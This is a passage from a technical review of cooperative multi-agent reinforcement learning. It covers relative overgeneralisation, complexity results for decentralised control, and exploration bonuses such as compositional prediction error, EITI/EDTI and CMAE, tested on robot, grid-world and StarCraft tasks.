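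Large penalties make the effect stronger, but it can occur without them. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) gives an example with no negative payoffs. The agents earn 10 if both play *a* and 0 if only one does. Otherwise, they earn 5 if both play *b*, 6 if one plays *b* and the other *c*, and 7 if both play *c*. Against a partner who chooses at random, *a* averages 3.3, *b* averages 3.7 and *c* averages 4.3, so the agents drift to *c*.

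Wei and Luke add that the effect needs at least three actions per agent. To check this for agents that each expect a partner to pick either action with equal probability, let the reward be $w$ for (a, a), $x$ for (a, b), $y$ for (b, a) and $z$ for (b, b). Agent 1 prefers b if $y + z > w + x$, and agent 2 prefers b if $x + z > w + y$. Adding the two conditions gives $z > w$, so (a, a) is not the best joint action. A test problem with only two actions per agent can therefore miss the effect.

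More information about the partner helps less than one might expect. Claus and Boutilier tested agents that could see each other's actions and learned a separate value for every joint action. These agents did little better than agents without this information, because each still chose its action by averaging the value of each option over what it expected its partner to do. Many current methods train each agent's separate policy with a centralised critic, a network that estimates how good the joint action was. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to show that such a critic produces, on average, the same policy updates as a separate critic for each agent.

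One remedy is to score each action by the best payoff it has ever produced. A then scores 11, so the agents choose it. This can fail when payoffs depend on luck. Suppose that (B, B) pays 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is still 7, but its best payoff is now higher than 11, so the agents choose B. Two common compromises are hysteretic Q-learning and lenient learning. Hysteretic Q-learning keeps a running value for each action, which it raises quickly after a good result and lowers slowly after a bad one. Lenient learning ignores most bad results early in training and gives them more weight later.

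Palmer and colleagues tested both compromises in a grid world with the climbing game built in, where two firefighters each make one irrevocable choice. The agents mostly learned the better joint policies when they could watch each other choose, but settled on worse ones under both methods when they could not. The problem is still open. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises such remedies for lacking a principled framework, and *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test because many algorithms get stuck on it.

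Adding a third agent can make the best joint action harder to find by trial and error. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a climbing game for $n$ agents with three actions each. The team earns $n$ if everyone plays the best action, 0 if only some do, and $n/2$ if nobody does. With two agents, if the partner acts at random, the best action and each of the other two average 0.67, so average reward favors none of them. With three agents and random partners, the best action averages 0.33 and each of the others 0.67, so average reward favors the wrong actions.

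### What a 0-or-1 reward changes

If the climbing game's 11 is replaced with 1 and every other reward with 0, A averages one third against a partner who chooses at random, and B and C average 0. A is at least as good as B or C whatever the partner does. Relative overgeneralisation requires either a worse joint action that still earns some reward or a penalty for attempting the best joint action alone, and a pure 0-or-1 reward has neither.

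If two agents play A with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected reward is $p_1 p_2$. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $p_1$ is $p_2$, so when agent 2 rarely plays A, the reward is almost flat and agent 1 gains little by learning its part. If each partner plays A 1% of the time, the slope is 0.01 for a pair and 0.0001 for a trio, where it is $p_2 p_3$. The algorithm also has to estimate the slope from actual attempts, and its estimate is exactly zero until one succeeds.

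Many of the joint actions that fail are also equilibria. If neither agent plays A, neither can improve the result by changing its action alone. With ten actions each, this is true of 81 of the 99 joint actions that fail. Changing alone doesn't make the result worse either, so the agents can leave these equilibria, but they have no incentive to.

A 0-or-1 reward also leaves a problem that Wei and Luke call miscoordination. Two arms might succeed with arm A at the left end of the bar and arm B at the right, or the other way round, but fail if both pick the same end. If its partner chooses at random, each arm then earns the same average reward at either end. Claus and Boutilier's learners quickly solved a simple game of this type, reaching each of the two solutions in about half of the trials.

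The trap returns when failed attempts are penalised. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a boulder-pushing task and a version of Level-Based Foraging that both penalise an agent for trying the joint task alone. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.1 for each failed attempt, the penalty used in the "-pen" foraging tasks, attempting is worthwhile when $q - 0.1(1-q) > 0$, where $q$ is the probability that the partner attempts. So $q$ must exceed 1/11, or about 9%, and an agent whose partner attempts 1% of the time does better to stop trying. In a task for three agents, both partners must attempt, so $q^2$ must exceed 1/11 and each partner must attempt more than about 30% of the time. Island has the same trap, because its treasures are a safe alternative and fighting the beast alone usually ends in death.

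On a real robot, motor wear or a penalty for dropping things could have the same effect. Success on a task with 0-or-1 rewards shows that a method can learn when all failed attempts earn the same reward, but it is weak evidence about tasks where clumsy attempts at cooperation are penalized.

### Required cooperation and worst-case difficulty

All of this assumes that the task needs every agent. Zhang and Kambhampati, whose definition of required cooperation applies to planning problems with known rules, also identify what can cause it. One cause is that the agents differ. For example, delivering a parcel may require both a truck, which cannot fly, and a plane, which cannot drive. If such differences are the only cause, a single "super agent" with all the abilities combined could do the job alone.

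Identical agents can need each other for two reasons. Some moves may be irreversible, as with the one-way roads in the two-truck example. Or the problem may contain a causal loop, in which a necessary action destroys a condition that another necessary action depends on. Zhang and Kambhampati illustrate the loop with a burglary. Two thieves start in a room with a diamond that they must move to another room. Taking the diamond locks the door, and the switch that unlocks it is outside. A thief working alone would be locked in, but a second thief can wait by the switch and unlock the door.

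They prove that if the agents do not differ and neither of the other causes is present, any single agent can reach the goal. A designer can check these conditions more quickly than the general question, which is PSPACE-complete. The theorem covers goals about the world, such as where the diamond is, but not goals about where the agents are. Pass has a similar loop, since the agent has to leave the switch to use the door that the switch holds open, but its goal concerns the agents' positions, so the theorem does not cover it. Like the rest of their analysis, the theorem also leaves out simultaneous pushes and lifts.

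Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study how hard it is to decide whether a team has a set of policies that reaches a given total reward in a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps. For one agent that sees the whole state, a computer can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is PSPACE-complete for one agent with a partial view and NEXP-complete for two or more agents with separate views. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem, and any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

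The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares on an enormous grid and shows each agent one of them. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing its partner's. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must fit together by the rules of the puzzle. The penalty for a mistake is 1. The agents can be sure of avoiding it only if their policies encode the same valid tiling of the whole grid, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

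The difficulty comes from what each agent cannot see. If both agents see the full state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with joint actions, which is easy in this sense. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a central policy that sees the full state, like the one Chitnis and colleagues train.

The complexity results also don't establish a general difference in difficulty between two agents and three. Bernstein and colleagues also studied teams whose combined observations reveal the whole state, and could prove NEXP-completeness only for three or more agents. They thought settling the two-agent case might reveal a significant difference. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), who define their model for two agents, report in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that later work found the two-agent case NEXP-complete as well.

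Goldman and Zilberstein also show that the difficulty varies widely between types of team problem, from NEXP down to polynomial time. Problems tend to be easier when each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state and its observations depend only on that part. Joint tasks built around a shared object break the first condition, as in Goldman and Zilberstein's example of two rovers pushing the same obstacle from different sides.

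Worst-case results describe whole families of problems as they grow, so a single task of fixed size may still be easy. In Push-Box, the agents can succeed by walking to the same side of the box and pushing together until it reaches the wall. A planner that knew the rules and controlled both agents could also search all 11.4 million states. The theorems also concern finding the best policies, whereas a benchmark requires only policies that succeed. However, Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that even approximating the best solution is just as hard in the worst case.

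A problem that is easy to plan can still be hard to learn. Bernstein and colleagues assume a planner that has the complete rules and rewards. A learner in Push-Box has to discover by accident that the box moves at all, which happens only when both agents push it together by chance. That is true however short the solution is. Bernstein and colleagues open their paper with two robots pushing a box, but the hard cases in their proof are very different tasks, in which the agents must agree on an exponentially large tiling.

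## Experiments with simulated robots: six two-agent tasks learned from a 0-or-1 reward

When a task gives no reward until two agents act together, one remedy is to add a bonus they can get sooner. In a 2020 study, Chitnis and colleagues tested such a bonus on bar pickup, ball pickup, bottle opening, corkscrew rotating, ant push and soccer. The learning curves no longer indicate what robots can do, since many two-arm policies now start from human demonstrations. The comparison is still useful because most of the methods share the same tasks, skills, 0-or-1 reward and learning algorithm, and differ only in the bonus.

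### A bonus for effects that neither arm has alone

The bonus compares what two arms do when they act at the same time to what they would have done acting one after the other.

1. Arm A takes 100,000 random steps while arm B is inactive. The researchers train a neural network, $f^A$, to predict from these steps how the bar moves when A acts.
2. Arm B takes 100,000 random steps while A is inactive, and the researchers train $f^B$ in the same way.
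3. The researchers freeze both networks and start training a policy that controls both arms.
4. At each step, the algorithm feeds the bar's state and A's action into $f^A$, then feeds the predicted state and B's action into $f^B$. The result is a composed prediction of where the bar would end up if A acted first and B second.
5. The arms act at the same time, and the algorithm pays them the distance between the composed prediction and the real outcome.

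With $s^{env}$ for the state of the object, $s^A$ and $s^B$ for the states of the arms, $a^A$ and $a^B$ for their actions and $\bar{s}^{env}$ for the object's real next state, the bonus is

$$r_1 = \lVert \bar{s}^{env} - f^B(f^A(s^{env}, s^A, a^A),\, s^B, a^B) \rVert.$$

Chitnis and colleagues call this the compositional prediction error. Ordinary curiosity methods reward an agent for the prediction errors of a model that keeps learning, so the bonus shrinks as the model improves. Here the solo networks stay frozen, so the agents get the bonus every time they lift an object together.

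Because neither network receives the other arm's position, the bonus can reward cooperation in which only one arm moves. Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Bimanual Manipulation Using Learned Task Schemas*, had already trained two arms on the same bottle task. In the solution their algorithm found, arm A grips the cap and arm B grips the base, then A twists while B does nothing. During the twist, $f^A$ has no information that B is holding the base, so it should predict that the whole bottle spins. Only the cap turns, so the bonus is large.

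### One step with the bar

Suppose both grippers already hold the bar, one at each end. The table gives invented heights for the bar's centre after one more step.

| Joint action | Composed prediction | Real outcome | Bonus | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lifts by 30 cm, B does nothing | 5 cm | 5 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Both lift by 20 cm | 8 cm | 20 cm | 0.12 | 0 |
| Both lift by 30 cm | 8 cm | 30 cm | 0.22 | 1 |

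The composed prediction stays low because neither network's training data included a raised bar. The bonus makes the biggest difference in the middle row, where the arms cooperate but miss the 25 cm target and so earn no task reward.

On this task the bonus works much like a dense reward for the bar's height, minus the height that one arm can gain by tipping it, and it does not require a rule written for bars. It does not help the arms learn to grip the bar, though. Gripping does not move the bar, as the solo networks predict, so two arms that hold both ends get no bonus until they lift.

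The distance covers the object's orientation as well as its position. The simulator stores orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and Chitnis and colleagues use a plain Euclidean distance. If that distance weights the four numbers the same as the three position coordinates in metres, an unpredicted quarter-turn gives a bonus of about 0.77, more than three times the bonus for the successful lift in the table. Two arms that twist the bar sideways could then earn a larger bonus than two arms that lift it, so the task reward needs a large weight.

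### Predicting the joint outcome

The compositional prediction error is available only after the arms have moved. Chitnis and colleagues therefore built another bonus, which they call prediction disparity. They train a joint network, $f^{joint}$, on the steps that both arms take together, and replace the real outcome with its prediction:

$$r_2 = \lVert f^{joint}(s, a) - f^B(f^A(s^{env}, s^A, a^A),\, s^B, a^B) \rVert.$$

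Prediction disparity contains no more information than the compositional prediction error, because the joint network can at best predict the real outcome exactly. The advantage of prediction disparity is that every part of it is a neural network, so the algorithm can calculate how the bonus would change with a slightly different action, which a simulator does not allow.

Chitnis and colleagues train their policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that samples actions and makes the ones that scored better than expected more likely. If both arms lift by 20 cm, PPO learns that 23 cm is better only after the policy has sampled longer lifts. With prediction disparity, the algorithm can work out that each extra centimetre of joint lift widens the gap by about a centimetre, and push the policy towards longer lifts directly. The full gradient has two parts,

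$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r^{full}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\bar\tau_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta}[r_2(s_t, a_t)]\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $r^{full}_t$ for the total reward at step $t$, and $\bar\tau_t$ for everything up to step $t$ except the action at that step. The left-hand part credits earlier choices for the reward that followed. The right-hand part is the direct calculation for the current action. In practice the researchers left PPO unchanged and added the right-hand part to its output, which counts the effect of the current action twice. They report that this hardly affected training in preliminary experiments.

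### What they compared

The central policy chooses a skill for each agent and learns the skill's settings, such as how far to lift. The total reward at each step is the bonus plus 10 times the task reward. The researchers trained every method five times from different random starting points and plotted the average success rate.

| Method | Bonus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | None; no learning | The skills alone do not make the tasks trivial |
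| Separate-agent surprise | Each agent learns alone to seek outcomes that its own model fails to predict; the two policies then run together | Poor |
| Task reward only | None | Fairly good, given enough steps |
| Joint surprise | Gap between $f^{joint}$ and the real outcome | Worse than the task reward alone |
| Compositional prediction error | Gap between the composed prediction and the real outcome | Faster than every method above |
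| Prediction disparity | Gap between the composed prediction and $f^{joint}$, with the direct gradient | Fastest overall |

In some cases, agents with a compositional bonus needed up to five times fewer steps than the alternatives to solve the task consistently. Fivefold was the best result among the six tasks, but on every task, agents with either version of the bonus learned faster than with the task reward alone or with joint surprise.

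The improvement from prediction disparity comes entirely from the direct gradient. With PPO alone, prediction disparity did worse than the compositional prediction error. This makes sense because the joint network starts untrained, so its early predictions are poor.

Joint surprise fails for a different reason. According to Chitnis and colleagues, its policies learn to exploit the joint network's mistakes. On their project page, they describe agents that affect the world in hard-to-predict ways, which does not always help with the task. For example, one arm alone can make a bar bounce off the table, and the bounce is hard to predict.

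The researchers also removed the task reward and trained on the compositional bonus alone. The agents learned to act together, producing effects that no sequence of solo actions would explain, but they did not solve the tasks because they had no information about what the task was. A success rate alone would not show that they had learned to act jointly.

Chitnis and colleagues also varied the weight on the task reward in bar pickup, with prediction disparity as the bonus. The final success rate was high once the weight was large enough for the reward from a success to exceed the bonus. They measured success only at the end of training, so the test could not show whether a very large weight slows learning by making the bonus negligible.

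The gain in soccer is harder to explain than the gain in bar pickup, because soccer requires a second player only through its possession rule. Solo models should easily predict a pass in which one player kicks and the other later receives, so such a pass should earn little bonus. The bonus is larger when both players affect the ball at the same step. The bonus may help mainly by drawing both players to the ball, which happens to satisfy the possession rule.

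### How much the arms had to learn

The skills removed most of the search. In bar pickup, each arm chooses between grasping, lifting and doing nothing, giving nine joint choices per step. If both arms choose at random, the chance that they both grasp and then both lift is 1 in 81. Each lift distance is between 0 and 50 cm, so the chance that both also lift by at least 25 cm is 1 in 324. Even if only one in ten of those attempts starts with good grips, the arms will succeed by chance about once in 3,240 tries.

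This explains why the task reward alone eventually works. Fifty simulations running in parallel can produce that many attempts quickly. An arm that also had to find the right motor commands from moment to moment would almost never succeed by accident. The experiment therefore shows that a bonus can speed up the search for the right combination of skills, but it gives much less evidence about whether a bonus could help two arms learn to lift from scratch. The ants and footballers had a similar head start, because the researchers had already trained them to move up, down, left and right.

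Knowledge of the object's position narrowed the search further. For the bar, a grasp position is a point along the bar itself, so an arm cannot reach for an empty part of the table. For the other three objects, the grasp position is within 10 cm of the object's centre in each direction. Even a random policy on these tasks therefore uses a fair amount of built-in knowledge.

The 2019 study by Chitnis and colleagues gives another reason to think that choosing skills was the main difficulty. It used the same four two-arm tasks and the same 0-or-1 reward, with no exploration bonus and only three steps per episode. The researchers assumed that the best sequence of skills is the same wherever the object is. They replaced part of the policy with a table that ignored the state and held one score for each skill at each step. After a success, the algorithm raised the scores of the skills the arms had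 used, and after a failure it lowered them. A neural network still chose the settings, such as where to grasp.

This change alone greatly reduced the number of steps needed on all four tasks. Learning was faster still when the researchers gave the arms the right sequence in advance. For the bar, that sequence has two steps, in which both arms grasp and then both lift. There are only 729 possible three-step sequences of joint skills for the bar task, and 4,096 for each of the others, which have four skills per arm.

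The compositional bonus and a better policy structure can each speed up learning on these tasks. The 2020 comparison did not include the 2019 method, so it is unclear which helps more or whether combining them would work better. If a fixed script of skills can solve the task, as in the 2019 result, neither arm has to watch its partner and respond. Each arm has to perform the right skill at the right step and adjust its grasp to the object.

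The central policy also weakens the evidence for cooperation because the study does not test whether two separate learners could find the same solution. In the separate-agent surprise baseline, each agent learned alone, with surprise as its only reward. The baseline's failure shows that two individually curious agents do not solve joint tasks by accident, but the experiment has no condition in which two agents learn side by side from the task reward.

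### Steps that the comparison leaves out

The learning curves omit the 200,000 random steps of solo practice, and counting them could change the comparison. Suppose learning takes 1,000,000 steps with the task reward alone and 200,000 with the bonus. Including solo practice raises the second figure to 400,000, so the speed-up falls from 5 times to 2.5 times. If the task reward alone needs only 250,000 steps and the bonus again makes learning 5 times faster, adding solo practice brings the total back to 250,000 and the speed-up disappears.

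Chitnis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tried giving the joint surprise baseline various numbers of extra steps to train its joint network in advance, again without any task reward. The baseline improved little and remained well behind the compositional bonus. This is good evidence that the bonus beats joint surprise because of what it rewards, not because its models had more training. The baseline that used the task reward alone received no extra steps, so this experiment doesn't settle that comparison.

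The omitted steps matter more on real arms than in simulation, where they take little time. In the 2019 study by Chitnis and colleagues, real arms needed six to eight hours for 2,000 skills. At that speed, 100,000 solo steps would take each arm 300 to 400 hours, or roughly two weeks without a break. The same study trained real arms on most of its objects in four to ten hours, after learning the sequence of skills in simulation.

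The bonus also needs the position and orientation of the object at every step. A simulator provides both directly, while a real robot would have to estimate them from camera images. Errors in the estimate would change the bonus, because the solo networks would not predict a sudden jump in the bar's estimated position, even if the bar had not moved. The solo networks could be trained in simulation instead, but then every difference between simulated and real friction would look like cooperation.

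### The missing solo baseline

None of the four baselines trains one agent alone on the task reward, but the solo data used to train $f^A$ and $f^B$ gives some evidence about whether one arm could lift the bar. To lift it alone with these skills, an arm would have to choose grasp and then lift, which happens by chance once in 9 tries, and a lift distance of at least 25 cm, which happens half the time. With three steps per episode, as in the 2019 version of the task, 100,000 steps make about 33,000 episodes. Even if only one grip in ten held, the data would contain nearly 200 lifts. Chitnis and colleagues say that neither network's training data included a lifted bar, which is strong evidence that one arm could not lift it.

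The same check would be more informative for ant push, where one ant might sometimes succeed alone. The paper does not report how often this happened in the solo data, though counting it would have taken almost no extra work. Without that count, we can't rule out that some of the success on ant push came from one ant doing the work alone.

### Later work on bonuses for cooperation

Chitnis and colleagues found that rewarding joint surprise hurts, but results from later studies of team-level curiosity are mixed. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* (2022) reports that a bonus for individual novelty is enough in some cooperative navigation tasks, while a bonus for collective novelty works better in others. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards new combinations of all the agents' observations,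 which worked better than rewarding each agent separately. In November 2026, Son and colleagues found that rewarding novelty in each agent's own state worked better than rewarding novelty in the joint state, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating novelty when the joint state has many dimensions.

These studies use different tasks, learning algorithms and definitions of novelty, so they do not directly contradict the 2020 result. But they show that the result should not be generalised to "joint curiosity is bad for joint tasks". Curiosity may work unusually poorly on the robot tasks because one arm can produce plenty of surprising motion unrelated to the goal.

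Son and colleagues also question adding a weighted bonus to the task reward, which is the 2020 study's method. In one of their tasks, eight agents must pass through a narrow corridor from opposite sides. A bonus with a weight of 0.1 helped the agents explore, but weights of 0.02 and 1 gave worse results. Their alternative lets agents explore only as much as they can without hurting the team's performance. At each step, the algorithm compares the improvement on the task with the amount by which exploration exceeds a budget, and trains on whichever is smaller.

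The 2020 joint surprise baseline used the same kind of weighted sum, but its bonus may have been on a quite different scale from the compositional one. Chitnis and colleagues varied the weight only for their own method, on one task, so an unsuitable weight could explain part of the baseline's poor performance.

A 2026 reward from Aydeniz and colleagues is also based on what would have happened without an agent's contribution, but needs no solo practice. The algorithm compares what the whole team observes with a version in which one agent's observation stays as it was a step earlier, as if that agent had done nothing. It roughly estimates how likely each version is by counting the past observations near it, and the reward depends on the difference. According to the paper's text, the method favours observations that fit well with the rest of the team, but the published procedure reverses the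 sign before computing the reward, so the reward is higher when the real version is rarer than the idle one. The tests use teams of three or more.

The compositional bonus misses cooperation that unfolds over several steps. If agent A permanently unlocks a door and agent B later walks through it, solo models that include doors and keys can predict each event, so neither earns a bonus, although B depended on A. Chitnis and colleagues suggest extending their method from single actions to sequences of actions. *MIR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards an agent when a teammate observes something new. Unlocking the door then earns A a bonus as soon as B's view changes, but A can also earn it by changing B's view in ways that don't help the team.

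In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), two simulated agents learned without a task under three kinds of intrinsic reward, including rewards for influencing each other. Under all three, they interacted with each other more than with lifeless objects or their partners' shadows. As in the 2020 runs without a task reward, the agents learned to engage with each other but needed a separate task reward to direct that engagement towards a goal.

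More recent work on two robot hands makes coordination easier in other ways. *DexDuet* (2026) lists methods that treat each hand as a separate agent, give the hands complementary roles, or train one hand before training both.

Nimonkar and colleagues question whether any bonus is needed. In their method, the agents receive one goal, such as a position for the robot to reach, and a network learns which future states tend to follow each agent's actions. Each agent then chooses the action most likely to lead to the goal. As in *RoboBallet*, hindsight experience replay turns failed attempts into training data.

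The experiments used simulated walking robots with a separate agent for each limb. The robot had to reach a random point within 10 metres, and succeeded at any step when it was within half a metre of that point. A standard method that trains each agent with PPO made no progress from the 0-or-1 reward. The goal-reaching agents learned to walk to the target, and on two of the robots they learned faster than a single controller trained with the same method.

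The result for a walking robot whose legs are separate agents may not transfer to two arms lifting a bar, because the legs belong to one body. One leg moving alone shifts the robot a little, which gives the network something to learn from. One arm pulling alone at a heavy bar may only tip it. Until both arms lift together, the data contain no example of a raised bar, and the network would have to extrapolate from tipped bars to a lifted one. The paper's robot experiments do not include such a task.

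## Experiments in grid worlds and StarCraft with sparse and dense rewards

The robot experiments kept the 0-or-1 reward and varied the bonus. Experiments on Push-Box, Pass and Secret Room, the grid tasks with the heavy box and the switch-operated doors, have also varied the reward. On the same task, a method can score perfectly or score zero depending on whether the agents are rewarded for progress and how many steps they train for.

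### Rewarding an agent for its effect on a partner

Wang and colleagues designed two bonuses for tasks in which one agent changes what another can do. In Pass, this happens when one agent is on a switch and the other is at the door. Two agents that each seek novelty seldom reach this position, because a curious agent has no reason to stay on a switch.

Their first method, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), gives agent 1 the total reward

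$$r + u_1 + \beta \log \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)},$$

where $r$ is the team reward, $u_1$ is a curiosity bonus that shrinks each time agent 1 revisits a state, and $\beta$ is a weight. The fraction compares two probabilities of agent 2's next state. The upper one takes both agents' states and actions into account, and the lower one only agent 2's.

Suppose agent 2 steps towards the door, and agent 1 has been on the switch in 1% of such cases so far. If agent 1 is there now, agent 2 gets through with probability 1, compared with 0.01 when agent 1's position is unknown, and the logarithm of this ratio is about 4.6. If agent 1 is elsewhere and agent 2 bumps into the closed door, the ratio is 1/0.99 and its logarithm is only 0.01. The bonus therefore goes to agent 1, which opens the door, rather than agent 2.

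Unlike the bonus of Chitnis and colleagues, the EITI bonus fades, because the lower probability rises as agent 1 holds the door more often. It fades slowly because the algorithm estimates both probabilities from counts over all of training.

Their second method, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), replaces the logarithm with

$$u_2 + \gamma \left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}\right) V_2(s'),$$

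where $V_2(s')$ estimates the reward agent 2 can still collect from the new state, including its curiosity bonus. In the door example, the bracket is 0.99. Agent 1 earns a lot for opening the door only if agent 2 has something to gain on the other side.

The difference matters in Secret Room, where only one of the three small rooms gives a reward. After 7,400 network updates, the EITI bonus was about equal at all three doors, while the EDTI bonus was higher at the useful door than at the others. EDTI also learned faster. On Pass, the EITI bonus marked the switches and the door within 100 updates, whereas the EDTI bonus took up to 2,100. EDTI's estimate of the partner's future reward is noisy early in training.

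On Push-Box, both methods reward the first joint push directly, because an agent that pushes alone does not move. The baselines struggled to earn any reward. A central controller with a curiosity bonus for the joint state solved Pass, but more slowly, because it tried every arrangement of the two agents without favouring the useful ones.

### A goal that both agents share

In 2021, Liu and colleagues took a different approach with cooperative multi-agent exploration (CMAE), which sends both agents towards the same unfamiliar state.

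1. The algorithm trains two sets of policies. The target policies learn from the task's reward, and the exploration policies learn to reach goals. The share of actions that come from the exploration policies falls to zero during training.
2. It stores every step and counts how often each variable in the state has taken each value. Push-Box has six variables, the row and column of the box and of each agent.
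3. Every few episodes, it picks one variable at random, favouring those whose values have occurred unevenly.
4. It draws a batch of stored states and selects the one with the rarest value of that variable. This state becomes the goal for both agents.
5. It trains the exploration policies on the stored steps, with an extra reward for reaching the goal.
6. Now and then it adds a combination of variables to the list, such as the row and column of the box together. Liu and colleagues allowed at most three variables in a combination.

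The measure of evenness in step 3 is the normalised entropy

$$\eta = -\frac{\sum_s p(s) \log p(s)}{\log |S|},$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of steps with value $s$ and $|S|$ is the number of values seen so far. It equals 1 if all values are equally common. The chance of picking a variable is proportional to $e^{-\eta}$. If the box has spent 99% of the steps in one column and 1% in the next, its column has $\eta \approx 0.08$. An agent that has wandered evenly over the grid has $\eta = 1$ for its own column, so the algorithm is about 2.5 times as likely to pick the box's column.

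The algorithm never picks a variable that has had only one value. If the box always starts in the same cell, the algorithm cannot pick the box's position until the first joint push.

### The same task with two rewards

Liu and colleagues ran each method five times for 3 million steps on the sparse and dense versions of the grid tasks. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random. The novelty bonus rewards agents for reaching states they have rarely visited.

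| Task and reward | CMAE | Q-learning | Q-learning with novelty bonus | EITI | EDTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-Box, sparse | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pass, sparse | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Secret Room, sparse | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Push-Box, dense | 1.38 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pass, dense | 5.00 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Secret Room, dense | 4.00 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

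The most informative comparison is with the two versions of Q-learning, because CMAE is built on Q-learning in these tasks. When the agents shared a goal and searched small parts of the state first, the success rate rose from 0 to 100%, whereas an ordinary novelty bonus did not produce this gain.

The maximum score on dense Push-Box is 1.6 if reaching the wall gives a reward of 1, as in the sparse version, because progress adds six rewards of 0.1. Plain Q-learning almost reached this maximum. CMAE scored lower, but its score varied by 0.21 between runs, so the gap is small by comparison. Still, its elaborate exploration gave no advantage.

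This result also shows that Q-learning failed on sparse Push-Box more because the task requires many joint pushes than because a single joint push is difficult. Even the first 0.1 requires a joint push, so the Q-learning agents must have made some by chance within 3 million steps. Without the extra rewards, they did not make enough of them to reach the wall. A box in the middle of the room is seven cells from the wall. If each agent picks one of four directions at random, the chance that both repeat a successful push at the next step is 1 in 16, and the chance of six repeats in a row is about 1 in 17 million. The pushes need not be consecutive, so the real odds are better, but they fall quickly with distance.

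Dense rewards helped Q-learning much less on Pass and Secret Room, where the extra rewards begin only once a door is open. CMAE scored more than twice as high as the other methods on these tasks. The scores are not enough to determine how often the Q-learning agents finished. Ten rewards of 0.1 and a final reward of 1 would add up to 2, but CMAE scored 5.00 on Pass, so some of the rewards must be larger than Liu and colleagues describe.

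They ran the same comparison on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it. The sparse reward is 1 for winning. The dense reward adds points for damage to the enemy, subtracts points for damage to the team, and adds 200 for a win. Here CMAE is built on QMIX, a method that learns a value function for each agent and combines them into an estimate of the team's reward. The table shows win rates.

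| Battle and reward | CMAE | QMIX | QMIX with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines against three, sparse | 47.7% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Two marines against one Zealot, sparse | 44.3% | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots, sparse | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Three marines against three, dense | 98.7% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Two marines against one Zealot, dense | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
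| Three Stalkers against five Zealots, dense | 81.3% | 75.0% | 78.1% |

A Zealot is stronger than a marine, so the two marines have to take turns shooting to keep it from settling on one target. With the dense reward, all the methods learn this, and their exploration methods make little difference. With the sparse reward, plain QMIX never wins, and CMAE wins less than half the time, with large differences between runs. The Stalkers have to scatter the Zealots and fight them one by one, which no method learned to do without the dense reward.

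Liu and colleagues also removed parts of CMAE in the three-marine battle. Without separate exploration policies, the win rate fell from 47.7% to 25.4%. When CMAE explored the full state instead of small parts of it, the rate fell to 9.4%, below that of QMIX with a simple novelty bonus. On this map, a shared goal helped little unless CMAE chose it from a small part of the state.

### Counting updates or counting steps

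The zeros for EITI and EDTI conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose agents learned all these grid tasks. Wang and colleagues plotted reward over up to 9,000 network updates, while Liu and colleagues plotted it over 3 million environment steps. Liu and colleagues ran the published EITI and EDTI code, which by default collects 512 steps in each of 32 parallel copies of the task before every update, or 16,384 steps in total. With these settings, 3 million steps allow only about 183 updates, or 2% of the training that Wang and colleagues plotted.

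Liu and colleagues also trained both methods for up to 500 million steps. Both then learned the three tasks, but far more slowly than CMAE. The table shows the steps, in millions, needed for an 80% success rate.

| Sparse task | CMAE | EITI | EDTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2.43 | 384 | 381 |
| Secret Room | 2.35 | 448 | 382 |
| Push-Box | 2.26 | 307 | 160 |

Influence bonuses work despite the zeros in the table, but they need 70 to 190 times as many steps. Shorter collection periods did not help. On Secret Room, halving the collection period from 512 steps left EITI at 54.8% and EDTI at 59.6% after more than 500 million steps, and cutting it to 128 left both at zero.

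Even the long runs do not fully match the original results. On Pass, 384 million steps at 16,384 steps per update is about 23,400 updates, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents learned the winning strategy within 9,000. The two groups may have counted steps differently or used different settings.

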